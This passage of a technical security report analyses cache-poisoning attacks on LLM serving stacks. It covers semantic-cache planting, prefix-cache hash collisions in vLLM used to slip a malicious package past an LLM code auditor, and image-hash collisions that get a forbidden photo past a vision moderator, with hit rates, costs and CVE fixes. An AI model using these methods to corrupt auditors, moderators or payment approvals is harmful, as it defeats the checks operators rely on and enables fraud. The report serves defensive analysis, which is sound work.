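The attack's success also depends on how closely the attacker's substitute model resembles the cache's embedding model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this with four public models. When the attacker and the cache used the same model, hit rates were 92% to 94%. Attacks transferred well between MiniLM and GTE (79% to 80%) and between E5 and BGE (82% to 87%). For the other mismatched combinations, hit rates were only 50% to 60%. The average over all twelve mismatched combinations was 64%.

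The main GPTCache experiment used BGE to attack a cache that ran E5, which is the most favourable of those twelve combinations. An attacker with a worse substitute model should expect a lower rate. The high results on AWS and Azure are therefore a little surprising. One possible reason is that both variants keep searching after a candidate fails on the target, so a poor substitute may slow the attacker down more than it reduces success. *LaCache* also found that transfer varies widely. Between 23% and 65% of the requests that a different version of the attack had tuned for BGE still matched under other families of embedding models.

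Zhang, Yao and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original attack, later compared several attacks on the same undefended cache, using about 800 planted entries for each. The attack from unrelated text succeeded 91.6% of the time, and the attack by Wu, Wang and colleagues succeeded 80.2% of the time. A third attack, which kept the planted request fluent and about as long as an ordinary question, succeeded 30.0% of the time. The high success rates therefore seem to depend partly on the attacker's freedom to send long or odd-looking text.

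### Customer-service messages and retrieved documents

In these experiments the attacker mostly knows the victim's question in advance. Wu, Ying and colleagues tested an attacker who could guess only the topic. They simulated a customer-service system that used GPTCache with its default settings, including a similarity threshold of 0.8. For the victims' queries, they used 100 messages from a public dataset, all from customers wanting to cancel a subscription. The attacker used an LLM to write many cancellation requests and added text that steered the replies towards a competing product.

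On average, 66% of the customers' messages hit a planted entry. The best result was 72%, with more than 500 planted entries, though the paper's introduction gives 75%. Generating 500 requests cost about $0.75.

The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because the cache never held genuine and planted entries together. A separate run with only genuine entries generally had a higher hit rate, which suggests that many customers would have matched a genuine entry first if both kinds had been present.

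A second experiment added retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant documents and puts them in the prompt before the question. The system retrieved three earlier customer-service dialogues for each request, and the cache compared the whole combined text. The average similarity between the attacker's requests and the customers' rose from 0.77 to 0.83, and 100 planted requests worked about as well as 500 had before. The researchers also lowered the threshold to 0.6, the default in their retrieval software, so retrieval may not explain all of the improvement. The share of hits that returned a poisoned answer fell to 92%. Wu, Ying and colleagues attribute this to the model sometimes answering the attacker's request correctly because of the retrieved dialogues.

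They suspect that similarity rose because the added text was identical in every request. If so, the result matters for approval workflows, whose prompts are mostly identical text.

The papers disagree about how much a stricter threshold would help. In Wu, Wang and colleagues' tests, attack success stayed roughly level until the threshold passed 0.95. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found a gradual decline between 0.75 and 0.90, and in the customer-service test the hit rate dropped sharply above 0.75. The tests used different embedding models and different victims. The victim in Wu, Wang and colleagues' tests repeats the target question word for word, while the customers wrote their own messages. An attacker who submits both requests to an approval workflow knows the exact wording of each, so a moderately stricter threshold may give less protection there than the customer-service result suggests.

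### Eviction, expiry and competing traffic

A planted answer lasts only as long as its cache entry. By default, GPTCache removes the oldest entry when its 1,000 places are full. Wu, Wang and colleagues simulated 500 users who each sent 40 requests every three hours, or nearly two requests a second overall. At that rate, if every request missed the cache, all 1,000 entries would be replaced in about nine minutes. An attacker would have to replant an answer less often in a larger cache and more often if there were more users.

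Other services remove entries after a fixed time. Alibaba's default is 10 seconds. AWS and Azure recommend an expiry time but set no default, so the researchers used 10 seconds there too. They estimate that keeping one answer in Alibaba's cache for a day would take about 8,600 requests and cost about $0.90. The number of requests may be a bigger obstacle than the money. The paper assumes ordinary users are limited to 40 requests every three hours, so the attacker would need about 27 accounts.

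Resending the request doesn't always keep the planted entry in the cache. If the cache removes entries strictly by age, a repeat request that hits the entry doesn't reset its age, so the attacker has to plant the answer again after the entry is removed. If a genuine user asks the question before the attacker does, the cache stores the correct answer, and the attacker's next request may hit that instead.

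Wu, Wang and colleagues varied the number of stored questions from 0 to 5,000 and found little effect on the attack, but success fell when the stored questions were very similar to the target. An attacker can wait for such entries to expire or send unrelated requests to push them out, and ordinary traffic also pushes some out. Wu, Ying and colleagues note that the most popular questions are still hard to poison because genuine requests keep renewing the correct entry. They also list rate limits, usage charges, CAPTCHAs and authentication as practical obstacles.

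Wu, Wang and colleagues concede that heavy traffic could make the poisoning intermittent, but argue that occasional hits are enough to spread misinformation or advertising. An attacker trying to get a fraudulent payment approved would need only one hit.

### How an approval request differs from a question

None of these response tests measured how often an altered payment request would receive an earlier request's approval. Their success rates can't be applied directly to payment approvals, and some of the differences between the two settings would raise the rate while others would lower it.

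Obtaining the answer should be much easier for an approval than for a factual question. To make a model give the wrong location for a conference, the attacker must add something that misleads it, but a supplier who wants the answer "approve" can submit a small, honest invoice and receive a correct approval. The planted request then doesn't need the misleading content that made the fluent attack on factual questions so difficult. The 30.0% success rate is therefore probably a poor guide to how often a fluent attack on an approval form would work.

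The two requests may also be easier to match because both use the company's template, though this doesn't help if the cache compares only the form's details. The supplier doesn't have to keep an entry in the cache until a stranger asks the right question, and can send the second request within seconds of the first. A 10-second expiry would be awkward for someone filling in a web form by hand, but not for a program.

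Other cached entries could help or hinder the attack. Most stored verdicts in a payment workflow are probably approvals, so a bad request might match one even if the supplier had planted nothing. But if the supplier tries the bad payment first and the model answers "refer", the cache stores that verdict under almost exactly the same text. Later attempts would probably match the stored "refer" more closely than any approval, and would be referred to an employee until that entry expired.

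## Hash collisions in the prefix cache

A semantic cache reuses answers for similar requests, but a prefix cache should reuse computation only when two prompts begin with exactly the same text. To poison a prefix cache, an attacker needs two different texts that hash to the same key. A good hash function makes such pairs practically impossible to find, but for a time vLLM did not use one. OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), a public record of the flaw, warns that maliciously constructed prompts could collide and "interfere with subsequent responses". Wu, Ying and colleagues then used collisions to get malicious code past an LLM auditor, at a cost of about five cents per collision. vLLM has since fixed the flaw, and its current default settings block the attack.

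### How each block gets its key

By default, vLLM splits a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens. A payment prompt of 1,000 tokens has 62 full blocks, with eight tokens left over. The server caches only full blocks, so the model processes those last eight tokens on every request.

Leaving aside extras such as image hashes, the key of block number i is

kᵢ = H(kᵢ₋₁, bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the block's tokens, kᵢ₋₁ is the key of the block before it, and H is the hash function. The first block has no predecessor, so the server uses a starting value, k₀, instead.

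The keys form a chain because a token's key-value states depend on everything before it. If one token near the start of a prompt changes, the key of its block changes, and so does every key after it.

When a request arrives, the server hashes its blocks and looks up the resulting keys. The lookup compares only the keys, not the original text, so the cache is only as reliable as the hash function.

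### What the model works from after a collision

Suppose two payment prompts are identical for 20 blocks and differ in block 21, where one describes a harmless payment and the other a fraudulent one. Suppose also that the two versions of block 21 happen to have the same key. The server processes the harmless prompt first and stores its states. When the fraudulent prompt arrives, the server finds an entry for block 21 and loads the states from the harmless version, so the model never processes the fraudulent text.

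One collision can also affect everything that follows. The key of block 22 depends only on the key of block 21 and the tokens in block 22. If both prompts continue with the same tokens, all their later keys match, and the server reuses the harmless prompt's states for the remaining full blocks. If the fraudulent prompt continues differently, the model processes the new text but relates it to a payment description that isn't in the prompt.

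To generate a reply, the model still needs the last token of the new prompt. Wu, Ying and colleagues point out that if the two prompts end in different tokens, the reply may match neither the one the harmless prompt would have received nor the one the fraudulent prompt should have received. This is probably a small obstacle in an approval workflow. Chat prompts usually end with a standard marker that shows where the reply begins, so two requests to the same workflow tend to end identically. The leftover tokens may matter more, because the model would read the real payment amount if it fell among the last eight tokens of the payment prompt.

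### Why anyone could compute vLLM's keys

The researchers tested vLLM 0.6.4, which computed its keys with Python's built-in `hash()`. This is a non-cryptographic hash function, designed to spread items evenly and quickly across a table in memory rather than to prevent deliberate collisions. Its output has 64 bits, so matching a particular key by blind guessing would take about 2^64 (18 billion billion) attempts, but the function's simple arithmetic allows much shorter searches.

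Python defends against deliberate collisions by mixing a random seed into the hashes of text strings. It picks a new seed each time a program starts, so the hashes change from one run to the next. The seed doesn't affect the hashes of whole numbers, however, and vLLM represents tokens as whole numbers.

Before Python 3.12, vLLM's keys were unpredictable, more or less by accident. vLLM used `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, as the starting value k₀. Python derived the hash of `None` from its memory address, which operating systems randomise. Every key in the chain depends on k₀, so restarting the server changed them all.

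Python 3.12 gave `None` a constant hash to make programs' results easier to reproduce. After that, a given prompt had the same keys on every machine running this version of vLLM. An attacker could search for a collision without sending the target any requests, then use it on any server with the same model and prompt. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, also says the Python change made an attack more feasible.

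### A harmless submission before a harmful one

Wu, Ying and colleagues built a code auditor on vLLM 0.6.4 and Python 3.12. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to act as a security analyst and look for vulnerabilities. One line of their malicious file loaded a hostile package under the name of a well-known one, so that the rest of the program would call the hostile one instead.

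The researchers also wrote a similar file that was harmless. It contained a comment with a few filler tokens, which a search program had chosen so that a block of the harmless file had the same key as the block with the malicious line. They then ran the audit in two ways:

- When they submitted only the malicious file, the model warned that a dependency might be poisoned.
- When they submitted the harmless file and then the malicious one, the model's second review no longer mentioned the problem.

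The cache log showed that the server had used computation from the harmless file when it reviewed the malicious one.

The filler was in the harmless file, so the malicious file contained nothing odd apart from the malicious line. A person who read that file closely would notice the strange package but find no sign of why the auditor had missed it.

In the paper's payment example, which the researchers did not test, a harmless prompt that explicitly asks for approval has the same cache key as the prompt for a fraudulent transaction.

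### A harmful block hidden within one submission

A second experiment with the same auditor needed no separate harmless file. This time the researchers put the filler after the malicious line and chose it so that the block containing that line had the same key as the first block of the same input. When the server reached the malicious block, it found this key in the cache and loaded the first block's states, roughly as if the first block appeared twice and the malicious line were missing. The auditor did not flag the malicious package.

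The attacker gains a further advantage if the first block belongs to the operator's standing instructions, because every request to the auditor begins with that block and ordinary traffic keeps it in the cache. But the filler then sits next to the malicious line, where a human reviewer might wonder about a meaningless comment.

This attack may depend more on the server's design. According to vLLM's documentation, when a newly filled block had the same key as a stored one, the older engine discarded the new block and used the stored one. The newer engine keeps both until the request ends. That could make it harder to hide a block in a single submission, but Wu, Ying and colleagues tested only the older engine.

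### How strong the evidence is

Finding a collision took about 30 minutes on a machine with two consumer-grade CPU cores and 128 GB of memory. The paper estimates the cost at about $0.05 on Amazon's cloud. That rate of ten cents an hour seems low for a machine with that much memory, but even at ten times the price, the attack would cost about $0.50.

The paper reports a 100% cache-hit rate for its prefix attacks, which shows that the server reliably loaded the wrong states. The evidence on how often this changes a verdict is limited. The paper describes one malicious line and one small model, and does not say how many times the researchers repeated each audit. They judged the outcome by searching the model's reply for the name of the malicious package, so a reply that expressed a vaguer suspicion would have counted as a failure to detect it.

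A stronger model would probably not have prevented the attack. It might have inferred from the surrounding code that something was wrong, but it could not have read a line that the server had replaced.

### What the attacker needs

**The attack requires prefix caching to be on.** According to vLLM's announcement of its newer engine, the older one left prefix caching off by default because it could slow the server down when few requests shared an opening. An operator running version 0.6.4 was therefore exposed only after turning it on. The newer engine turns it on by default.

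**The requests must reach the same cache.** Two submissions to a code auditor normally do if it runs on a single server. In a larger installation, each server may have its own cache, and the harmful submission may go to a server that never processed the harmless one. The single-submission attack avoids this problem.

The attacker must also know the exact text that comes before the colliding block. An open-source auditor's prompt may well be public, but a company's private payment template is harder to obtain. To convert text into the right token numbers, the attacker needs the model's tokeniser, which is public for open models. Even a small unpredictable element near the start of the prompt, such as a random request number, would ruin a collision computed in advance. It would also prevent most legitimate reuse, leaving the operator with little benefit from the cache.

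Besides knowing the prompt, the attacker needs somewhere to put the filler. Code auditing is unusually convenient for this because programmers can write anything in a comment and the program will still run. A payment form's amount field that accepts only digits has no room for filler, but a free-text invoice description might.

**The key must not already be in use.** If the malicious file goes through the auditor first, the server stores that file's states under the key, and the harmless file then reuses them instead of replacing them. So the attacker has to send the harmless file first. This is easy when both files are new, since nobody else has submitted them.

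An opening that many people share is much harder to poison, as is a popular question in a semantic cache. Wu, Ying and colleagues found an exception in chat services that include the current date in their standing instructions. Each new date creates a new key, so an attacker whose request arrives before the day's first genuine one could affect everyone who uses that opening until the date changes. They reproduced this on their own server with the published instructions of the chatbot Grok, but did not test Grok itself. An approval prompt that includes the date would have the same weakness, though this hardly matters for an attacker who controls both submissions.

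Finally, the harmless entry must still be in the cache when the harmful request arrives. vLLM removes the least recently used blocks first, and within a finished request it removes later blocks before earlier ones. On a busy server, a colliding block deep in a prompt is therefore among the first removed. An attacker can make early removal less likely by sending the two requests close together.

An attacker can also check some of these conditions from outside. OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025) describes a related flaw, CVE-2025-46570, in which vLLM's response times reveal whether a prefix is already in the cache. With a shared prefix of eight tokens, a timing test scored 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

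### Random seeds

The first fix made the keys unpredictable again by starting the hash chain from a value that differs each time vLLM runs. This adds essentially no overhead, since the server does the same hashing as before. The flaw affects versions before 0.7.2, according to Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-25183 vllm*, which reproduces the advisory.

Accidental collisions remain possible but are very rare. The OSV advisory puts them at about one per trillion requests for a cache of typical size. Wu, Ying and colleagues make a similar calculation for an attacker who can only guess. They assume a cache of 50,000 prompts with 400 tokens each. At 16 tokens per block, each prompt has 25 blocks, so the cache holds 1.25 million keys. Each new message of the same length has 25 chances to match one of them:

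2^64 / (25 × 1,250,000) ≈ 590 billion messages

The paper rounds this up to 2^40, about 1.1 trillion, and estimates the cost at $88 million. With the unrounded number, the estimate would be about $47 million.

The difference is unimportant because the calculation counts a match between any two blocks, and most such matches wouldn't help the attacker. To match one particular block, the attacker would need about 1.25 million times as many messages.

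The attacker might try to discover the seed. Wu, Ying and colleagues note that this would require sending requests and watching for cache hits, which the timing flaw makes easier, but they do not demonstrate it. Python's `hash()` was not designed to keep a seed secret, so a random seed is a weaker protection than the dollar figure suggests.

### SHA-256 and its cost

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-25183* recommends switching to a hash function less prone to collisions, such as SHA-256, as the best way to avoid them. With SHA-256, finding any two inputs that collide takes about 2^128 computations, and finding an input that matches one given key takes about 2^255 on average. The lower number applies to an attacker who writes both the harmless and the harmful submission and can vary both, but it is still far beyond any existing computer.

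vLLM's developers hesitated over speed. In a thread on their forum, *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, one participant measured how long it took to hash 50,000 tokens:

| Processor | Python's `hash()` | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple M2 | 0.68 ms | 3.58 ms |
| Intel Xeon, 2.2 GHz | 1.53 ms | 7.78 ms |

SHA-256 was about five times slower in these tests, and Wu, Ying and colleagues put the difference at ten times. But the extra time is tiny. An earlier edition of vLLM's documentation gives it as 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, which comes to at most 0.2 milliseconds for the 1,000-token payment prompt. Larger blocks would reduce it because the server would compute fewer hashes.

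vLLM offered SHA-256 as an option from version 0.8.3, but an operator who kept the default settings on a version from 0.7.2 up to 0.11 had only the random seed.

A cache can also avoid hashing. SGLang, another widely used inference server, finds the longest shared prefix by comparing the token sequences themselves, so an attacker cannot make two different texts match.

### Advisories and vendor responses

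Wu, Ying and colleagues received three CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for security flaws, but left them out of the paper to keep its review anonymous. CVE-2025-25183 matches their description of the vLLM flaw. OSV lists its severity as low (2.6 out of 10). The score is based on the assumptions that an attack is difficult, needs another user's participation, and does limited damage to data integrity.

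Those assumptions suit a chatbot better than an approval workflow. An attacker who submits both requests needs no one else to take part, and the damage depends on what the workflow does with the verdict. A severity score for an inference server can't account for a payment system connected to it later. Low scores may also delay repairs, since many organisations fix the highest-rated flaws first. However, Fluid Attacks lists an estimated probability of exploitation of only about 0.03%.

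A second identifier, CVE-2025-1953, covers a fault in AIBrix, software that coordinates groups of vLLM servers. OSV's *CVE-2025-1953* (2025) places the fault in version 0.2.0, in the part of the gateway that keeps an index of cached prefixes, and gives it a severity score of 2.1. *Submit #509958* (kexinoh, 2025), the report behind this entry, traces the fault to the use of xxHash, a fast hash function, with a fixed default seed. AIBrix fixed it in version 0.3.0.

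For a collision in AIBrix, the report mentions polluted caches and response errors, but the official score lists no effect on integrity. If the gateway uses its index only to choose a server, a false match would waste time without changing an answer, which might explain the score.

Wu, Ying and colleagues also examined other inference software. All the hash functions in the table are non-cryptographic.

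| Software | How it identified a prefix | Collisions possible | Response by the time of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Python's `hash()` | Yes | Fixed |
| AIBrix | xxHash | Yes | Fixed |
| LMDeploy | Python's `hash()` | Yes | Confirmed |
| rtp-llm | Jenkins hash | Yes | Confirmed |
| Text Generation Inference | xxHash | Yes | Not among the vendors listed as notified |
| TensorRT-LLM | FNV-like hash | No | – |
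| SGLang | Comparison of token sequences | No | – |

The paper does not explain why TensorRT-LLM is not affected despite its weak hash function. It also does not cover closed services such as OpenAI's and Google's, because their hash functions are not public. A company that sends its approval requests to one of these services has to ask the provider which hash function it uses.

### Current defaults

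A new vLLM installation uses SHA-256, so the attacks on the code auditor should not work against it. The random seed has had a more complicated history because servers with different seeds compute different keys for the same text. Large installations need the keys to match when several servers share stored computation, or when a router sends each request to the server that already holds the computation for its opening.

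Operators worked around the problem by giving every server the same fixed seed. *Use deterministic hashing for KV events always*, PeaBrane's request to vLLM's developers, proposed using SHA-256 everywhere so that nobody would have to set a seed. A shared seed is safe as long as it is secret, so one copied from a public setup guide gives no protection. Both kexinoh and Wu, Ying and colleagues recommend a secret seed for groups of servers.

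vLLM has since changed the default. Its release notes for *v0.29.0* announce that the starting value is now deterministic, so operators of distributed caches no longer need to fix the seed. With SHA-256 this is a reasonable choice, because the function resists collisions even when the attacker knows the starting value.

vLLM still offers xxHash as a faster alternative. Its documentation warns that a non-cryptographic hash increases the risk of collisions and could even leak private information between customers. An operator who selects xxHash in version 0.29.0 without setting a secret seed or salt would apparently have the same combination that made version 0.6.4 vulnerable, a non-cryptographic hash with a predictable starting value. The 128-bit xxHash keys are twice as long as the old ones, which rules out blind guessing but does not make the function resistant to a deliberate search for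 collisions. For an approval workflow, saving a fraction of a millisecond per request is not worth that risk.

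## Collisions between images and other media

SHA-256 protects vLLM's prefix cache because the server hashes every token of the text. vLLM used a strong hash function, BLAKE3, for images from the start, but two different pictures could still share a key because the software discarded some of the information that distinguished them before computing the hash. Wu, Ying and colleagues used this flaw to get a forbidden photograph past an automated moderator without searching for a collision.

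### Why servers store processed images

Before a language model can use a picture, the server has to decode the file, resize the image and run it through the vision encoder. LMCache (2025), a project that stores key-value states for vLLM servers, notes that one image can add thousands of tokens to a prompt, and that without reuse the server must encode an identical image again for every query. An invoice workflow might send the same scan to the model twice, once to extract the amount and once to check it against the spending rules, so the server can store the processed scan to avoid repeating these steps.

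According to vLLM's *Security*, vLLM uses an image's identifier in the cache of prepared images, the cache of encoder outputs and the keys of the prefix cache, so a mistaken match can cause errors in any of them. If two requests have colliding images and the same text before them, the server can reuse the model's key-value states. If the text differs, the server can still reuse the stored encoder output, so the model reads the new text with the old image.

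### Same bytes, different pictures

When vLLM serialised an image to compute its cache key, it used the pixel data (d in the formula) but left out the metadata (m). It called a function in a common Python imaging library that returns the pixels row by row without marking where each row ends. OSV's *GHSA-c65p-x677-fgj6* (2025), the public record of the flaw, gives the example of a 30 × 100 image and a 100 × 30 image. Both have 3,000 pixels, and if those pixels come in the same order, the two images produce the same bytes, so BLAKE3, like any hash function, returns the same key for both.

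Colour palettes cause the same problem. Some image files store a short table of colours and, for each pixel, only the number of an entry in that table. vLLM hashed the numbers but not the table. Wu, Ying and colleagues show two black-and-white pictures that have identical pixel numbers but look plainly different because their palettes differ. Two pictures that differ only in their palettes can both be legible, whereas changing a picture's dimensions usually scrambles it.

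The researchers found that many other projects, including Apple's ml-ferret and Hugging Face's diffusers, use the same library function to identify images. Whether that creates a vulnerability depends on what each project does with the identifier.

Video shares the flaw because software represents a clip as a grid of numbers with several dimensions, including height, width and time. If the software flattens the grid into one sequence without recording its shape, two clips with different frame sizes can produce the same bytes. Tensors, the numerical arrays that a client can send in place of a picture, have the same flaw. Audio was less affected because vLLM loaded a recording as a single channel, which is already one sequence, so flattening it lost no structure.

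### The moderation experiment

Wu, Ying and colleagues imagined a club for cat lovers that wants to keep dog photographs off its site. They ran Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a small open model that can read images, on vLLM and instructed it to check each post for dogs. Then they took a photograph of a dog and made a second version by changing only the dimensions in its metadata. The pixel bytes stayed the same, but the picture became unrecognisable. The test had three steps:

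1. They submitted the dog photograph to a clean cache, and the model found the dog.
2. They cleared the cache and submitted the distorted version. The model found no dog.
3. They submitted the original photograph again. It matched the distorted version's cache entry, and the model reported no dog.

The demonstration used one task and one pair of images. The paper does not report the number of trials, so it does not establish a success rate. The false match should occur every time, because the same bytes always produce the same key. The model's reaction is less certain. A different model, or a prompt with instructions to refer unreadable pictures to a person, might have stopped the photograph at the third step.

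Even so, the attack was much easier than the one on the code auditor. It needed no 30-minute search, and its cost was negligible. The image's key also doesn't depend on the surrounding text, so the attacker has less need to know the operator's prompt. The photograph that got past the moderator was ordinary, with no filler for a human reviewer to notice. Only the distorted picture looked suspicious, and the moderator had already passed it as harmless.

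The attacker may not have to submit the pictures. Wu, Ying and colleagues also consider an attacker who publishes them on the open web for an automated agent to collect.

### Repairs in vLLM and TensorRT-LLM

The flaw in vLLM is CVE-2025-46722. OSV lists versions 0.7.0 to 0.8.5 as affected and 0.9.0 as fixed, but Wu, Ying and colleagues report running their experiments on 0.6.4, so versions older than 0.7.0 may also be vulnerable. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* warns that an attacker could "poison the cache" and offers no workaround that meets the company's standards, so the practical remedy is to upgrade.

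OSV rates the flaw as medium severity, 4.2 out of 10, with no effect on integrity. That rating is hard to reconcile with the advisory's warning about images deliberately constructed to have different meanings but the same hash, or with a moderator that changed its answer.

vLLM fixed the collisions by first converting each image to RGBA, which gives every pixel its own red, green, blue and transparency values. The conversion applies the palette, so images with different colours no longer have the same pixel values. vLLM then hashes the shape of the pixel array along with its contents, so a 30 × 100 image and a 100 × 30 image get different hashes. The hash now also includes the shape for video and tensors.

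A later version of vLLM hashes the bytes of the original file when it has them. Otherwise it hashes the colour mode, the pixels with their shape and number type, and any palette. Hashing the file is stricter than converting it, because two copies of one picture in different formats get different keys. The server has to process both copies, but developers do not have to predict every way a conversion might lose information. vLLM's current code also adds the model's name and the processing options to the key, since the same file can produce different encoder outputs at different settings.

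Wu, Ying and colleagues report that TensorRT-LLM adopted their serialisation method in full for images and other media. They list its image cache, which uses SHA-256, as not vulnerable to collisions.

### Shortened hashes in SGLang and LMCache

SGLang's image cache computed SHA-256 for images in ordinary memory but kept only part of the result. For images already on the graphics processor, it used a simplified version of xxHash, which an attacker can run backwards to construct a matching image directly.

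SGLang replaces each image in the prompt with a placeholder number derived from the image's hash, which at first had only 30 bits. Its prefix cache compares token sequences directly, which protects against collisions between texts, but for an image it compares only the placeholder. SGLang later added a separate image cache with 64-bit keys, and Wu, Ying and colleagues produced a working 64-bit collision by changing a few pixels. Such a collision is more useful to a forger than one that depends on image dimensions, because both pictures can look normal.

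LMCache kept even less of the hash. *LMCache 729ff73 Cache poisoning*, a report in the public vulnerability database VulDB, explains that the software shortened image identifiers to 16 bits before using them in its cache keys. In the reporter's test with random identifiers, the first collision came after about 260 identifiers on average. The table shows how quickly the risk of a collision grows as a hash gets shorter, assuming the hash spreads images evenly.

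| Bits kept | Where | Images needed for an even chance that two share a value | Average attempts to match one given image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | LMCache | 300 | 66,000 |
| 30 | SGLang's placeholder | 39,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 64 | SGLang's image cache | 5 billion | 18 billion billion |

Identifiers of only 16 bits can collide by chance, without an attacker. If a cache held 1,000 different scans, a new scan would have about a 1.5% chance of sharing an identifier with one of them. The model would then answer from the wrong scan if the rest of the prompt also matched.

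OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) traces LMCache's flaw to version 0.3.1, the same release that introduced image caching, and lists version 0.5.5 as fixed.

VulDB's *sgl-project/ sglang 0.5.11 Cache Poisoning* (May 2026) found that SGLang's keys still had only 64 bits and omitted the data's shape and number type, much as vLLM's once did. The keys also left out the boundaries between tensors in a list, so two lists that divided the same numbers differently could share a key. OSV's *CVE-2026-10775* (2026) lists versions up to 0.5.11 as affected. The proposed fix was still awaiting acceptance when that entry was last updated in late October. NVIDIA's documentation for Dynamo, which coordinates groups of inference servers, describes SGLang's prefix-cache placeholder as still having 30 bits.

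Both official records list a severity score of 1.1 out of 10 and classify the attacks as local, meaning that the attacker needs access to the machine. But in both underlying reports, the attacker only sends images to the service, which is a more realistic assumption for a workflow that accepts uploads from strangers. The person who reported the LMCache flaw rated it 7.4.

According to the SGLang report, cache entries that survive an upgrade under the old keys can remain unsafe unless the operator clears them or changes the key format.

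### Identifiers supplied by the caller

Hashing a large image takes time, so vLLM lets the calling program supply its own identifier instead. If two requests use the same identifier for different images, the server discards the second image and uses what it stored for the first. vLLM's security guide therefore recommends long random identifiers and warns against filenames, user IDs and other predictable values.

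A developer of a payment workflow might well use the invoice number, which looks unique, as the cache key. But if a supplier submitted a harmless scan and then a different scan under the same number, the model would review the first scan both times. This would not involve a hash function, and an honest supplier could cause the same error by sending a corrected invoice.

Web addresses make poor identifiers for a similar reason. NVIDIA explains that Dynamo's default setup for vLLM hashes the full address of an image and passes the hash to vLLM as the identifier. This is safe for addresses that contain the image data itself. But the owner of a site can replace the image at an ordinary web link without changing the address, and the model may keep using the old image. Dynamo has an option to hash the decoded image instead.

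### Scanned invoices, receipts and identity documents

None of these sources tested a collision on a business document, so what follows is inference from how the caches work.

A collision helps an attacker only if a person or another program uses the real picture. On the cat club's site, for example, visitors see the dog. If a model reads the payment amount from a scanned invoice, a collision would make it read the amount on the earlier invoice, so the supplier would gain nothing from the larger amount on the new one. But if a separate text-recognition program extracted the amount and the model only checked for forgery or policy breaches, the model could approve the earlier invoice while the company paid the amount on the new one. An identity check might be vulnerable in the same way if the model looked for signs of editing while other software compared the portrait with a selfie.

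In many workflows, an employee who wants to claim for a forbidden purchase could commit a simpler fraud by attaching a permitted receipt and typing in the false amount. The collision's only advantage is that the file on record is the real receipt, which matters if someone looks at it later.

The type of collision also matters. An invoice with the wrong dimensions would probably be unreadable, and a model that has to find a supplier's name and an amount should refuse to approve it. Collisions that use palettes or shortened hashes are more worrying for documents because both versions can be legible. Common practices such as converting every upload to JPEG, which has no palettes, before calling the model would have made the palette attack difficult even on an old version of vLLM.

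Accidental mix-ups with LMCache would depend on the prompt's layout. If the supplier's details came before the scan, two suppliers' prompts would differ before the image, and the cached states would not match. If the scan came first, LMCache could reuse the cached states from one supplier's invoice for another's.

The simplest precaution may be to stop reusing cached data between requests. Two suppliers rarely send the same scan, so an invoice workflow saves little by matching images across submissions. The SGLang code in VulDB's report includes a setting that gives every image a random identifier, which would prevent an attacker from preparing a match. A program using vLLM can get a similar effect by supplying a new random identifier for each submission.

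Even with a correct cache key, the model and an employee may see different versions of a document. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3406* (2026) describes a separate flaw in vLLM versions 0.11.0 to 0.23.0. These versions ignored the rotation tag that cameras add to photographs, mishandled transparency in some PNG files and loaded only the first frame of an animation. A faint or hidden element on a transparent layer could become visible to the model, and a receipt photographed sideways could reach it in the wrong orientation. vLLM's developers have since merged a fix. A workflow can avoid such differences by converting each upload once to a plain, correctly rotated image and giving that same file to the model, the other software and the archive.

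## From a poisoned entry to an executed action and its audit record

Suppose the cache returns the "approve" it stored for the printing firm's $480 bill when the firm requests $4,800. The workflow's code reads "approve" and calls the bank's payment service with the amount and account number from the new form. It then marks the invoice as paid, emails the supplier and updates the accounts. No step reports an error, because each one receives the kind of input it accepts.

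Later steps rarely catch a mistake like this. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a benchmark in which agents recovered worst when a tool returned plausible but corrupted data without an error code, because the agents trusted it. It also cites tests in which blind retries repeated the original error. With a poisoned response cache, a retry would hit the same entry again.

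### Verdicts, plans, tool calls and tool results

The harm depends on what the cache stores, because a false hit combines something from the old request with something from the new one.

| Stored item | Comes from the old request | Comes from the new request |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Approve" | Payee, account and amount |
| Plan | The order of the steps | Names and numbers |
| Tool call | The action and its details | Perhaps only the user's account |
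| Tool result | A fact, such as a bank balance | The decision based on that fact |

A stored verdict suits a fraudulent supplier best, since the supplier chooses the new amount and the old approval releases it.

Cached plans are more flexible. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) turns an agent's completed task into a template without names or numbers. When a later task has the same keyword, a small model fills in the new details. This cut costs by about half while keeping about 97% of the accuracy. The paper uses templates because reusing whole answers to similar requests gave many false hits, as an agent's answer often depends on outside data. But in an approval workflow, a template made from a small invoice might lack the step that asks a manager for consent, and a large invoice with the same keyword could then skip that step.

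A tool call is a model's structured instruction to run other software, such as a command to send money. Reusing a tool call repeats the old action with the old details, which may be unrelated to the new request.

Storing a tool's result is safer if the tool only looks something up, but the result can go out of date. *TVCACHE* (2026) reuses a result only if the tool's environment is in exactly the same state. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses expiry times instead. It never reuses the results of commands such as transactions, but by default it keeps real-time data for 60 seconds and static knowledge for an hour. A language model sorts requests into these categories with nearly 90% accuracy.

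Some of the remaining mistakes could be serious. If the cache treated a payment as a lookup, a second identical payment would return "paid" without sending any money. Even correctly classifying a bank balance as a lookup could cause errors, because two payments within the same minute might each look affordable against the same cached balance.

Stored permissions go out of date too. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a program, produced in a self-improvement experiment, that carried out a request whenever a stored permission looked current. The program checked this by comparing two stored values, but neither changed when the role policy did, so it kept using a permission that no longer applied.

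### A question about market news that sold shares

Zhang, Liu and colleagues used a trading agent to demonstrate the whole path from a cache entry to an action. The agent ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model, with GPTCache in front of it, and had a tool for buying and selling shares. In a normal run, a user asked for investment advice based on recent news. The agent gave a cautious answer and made no trade.

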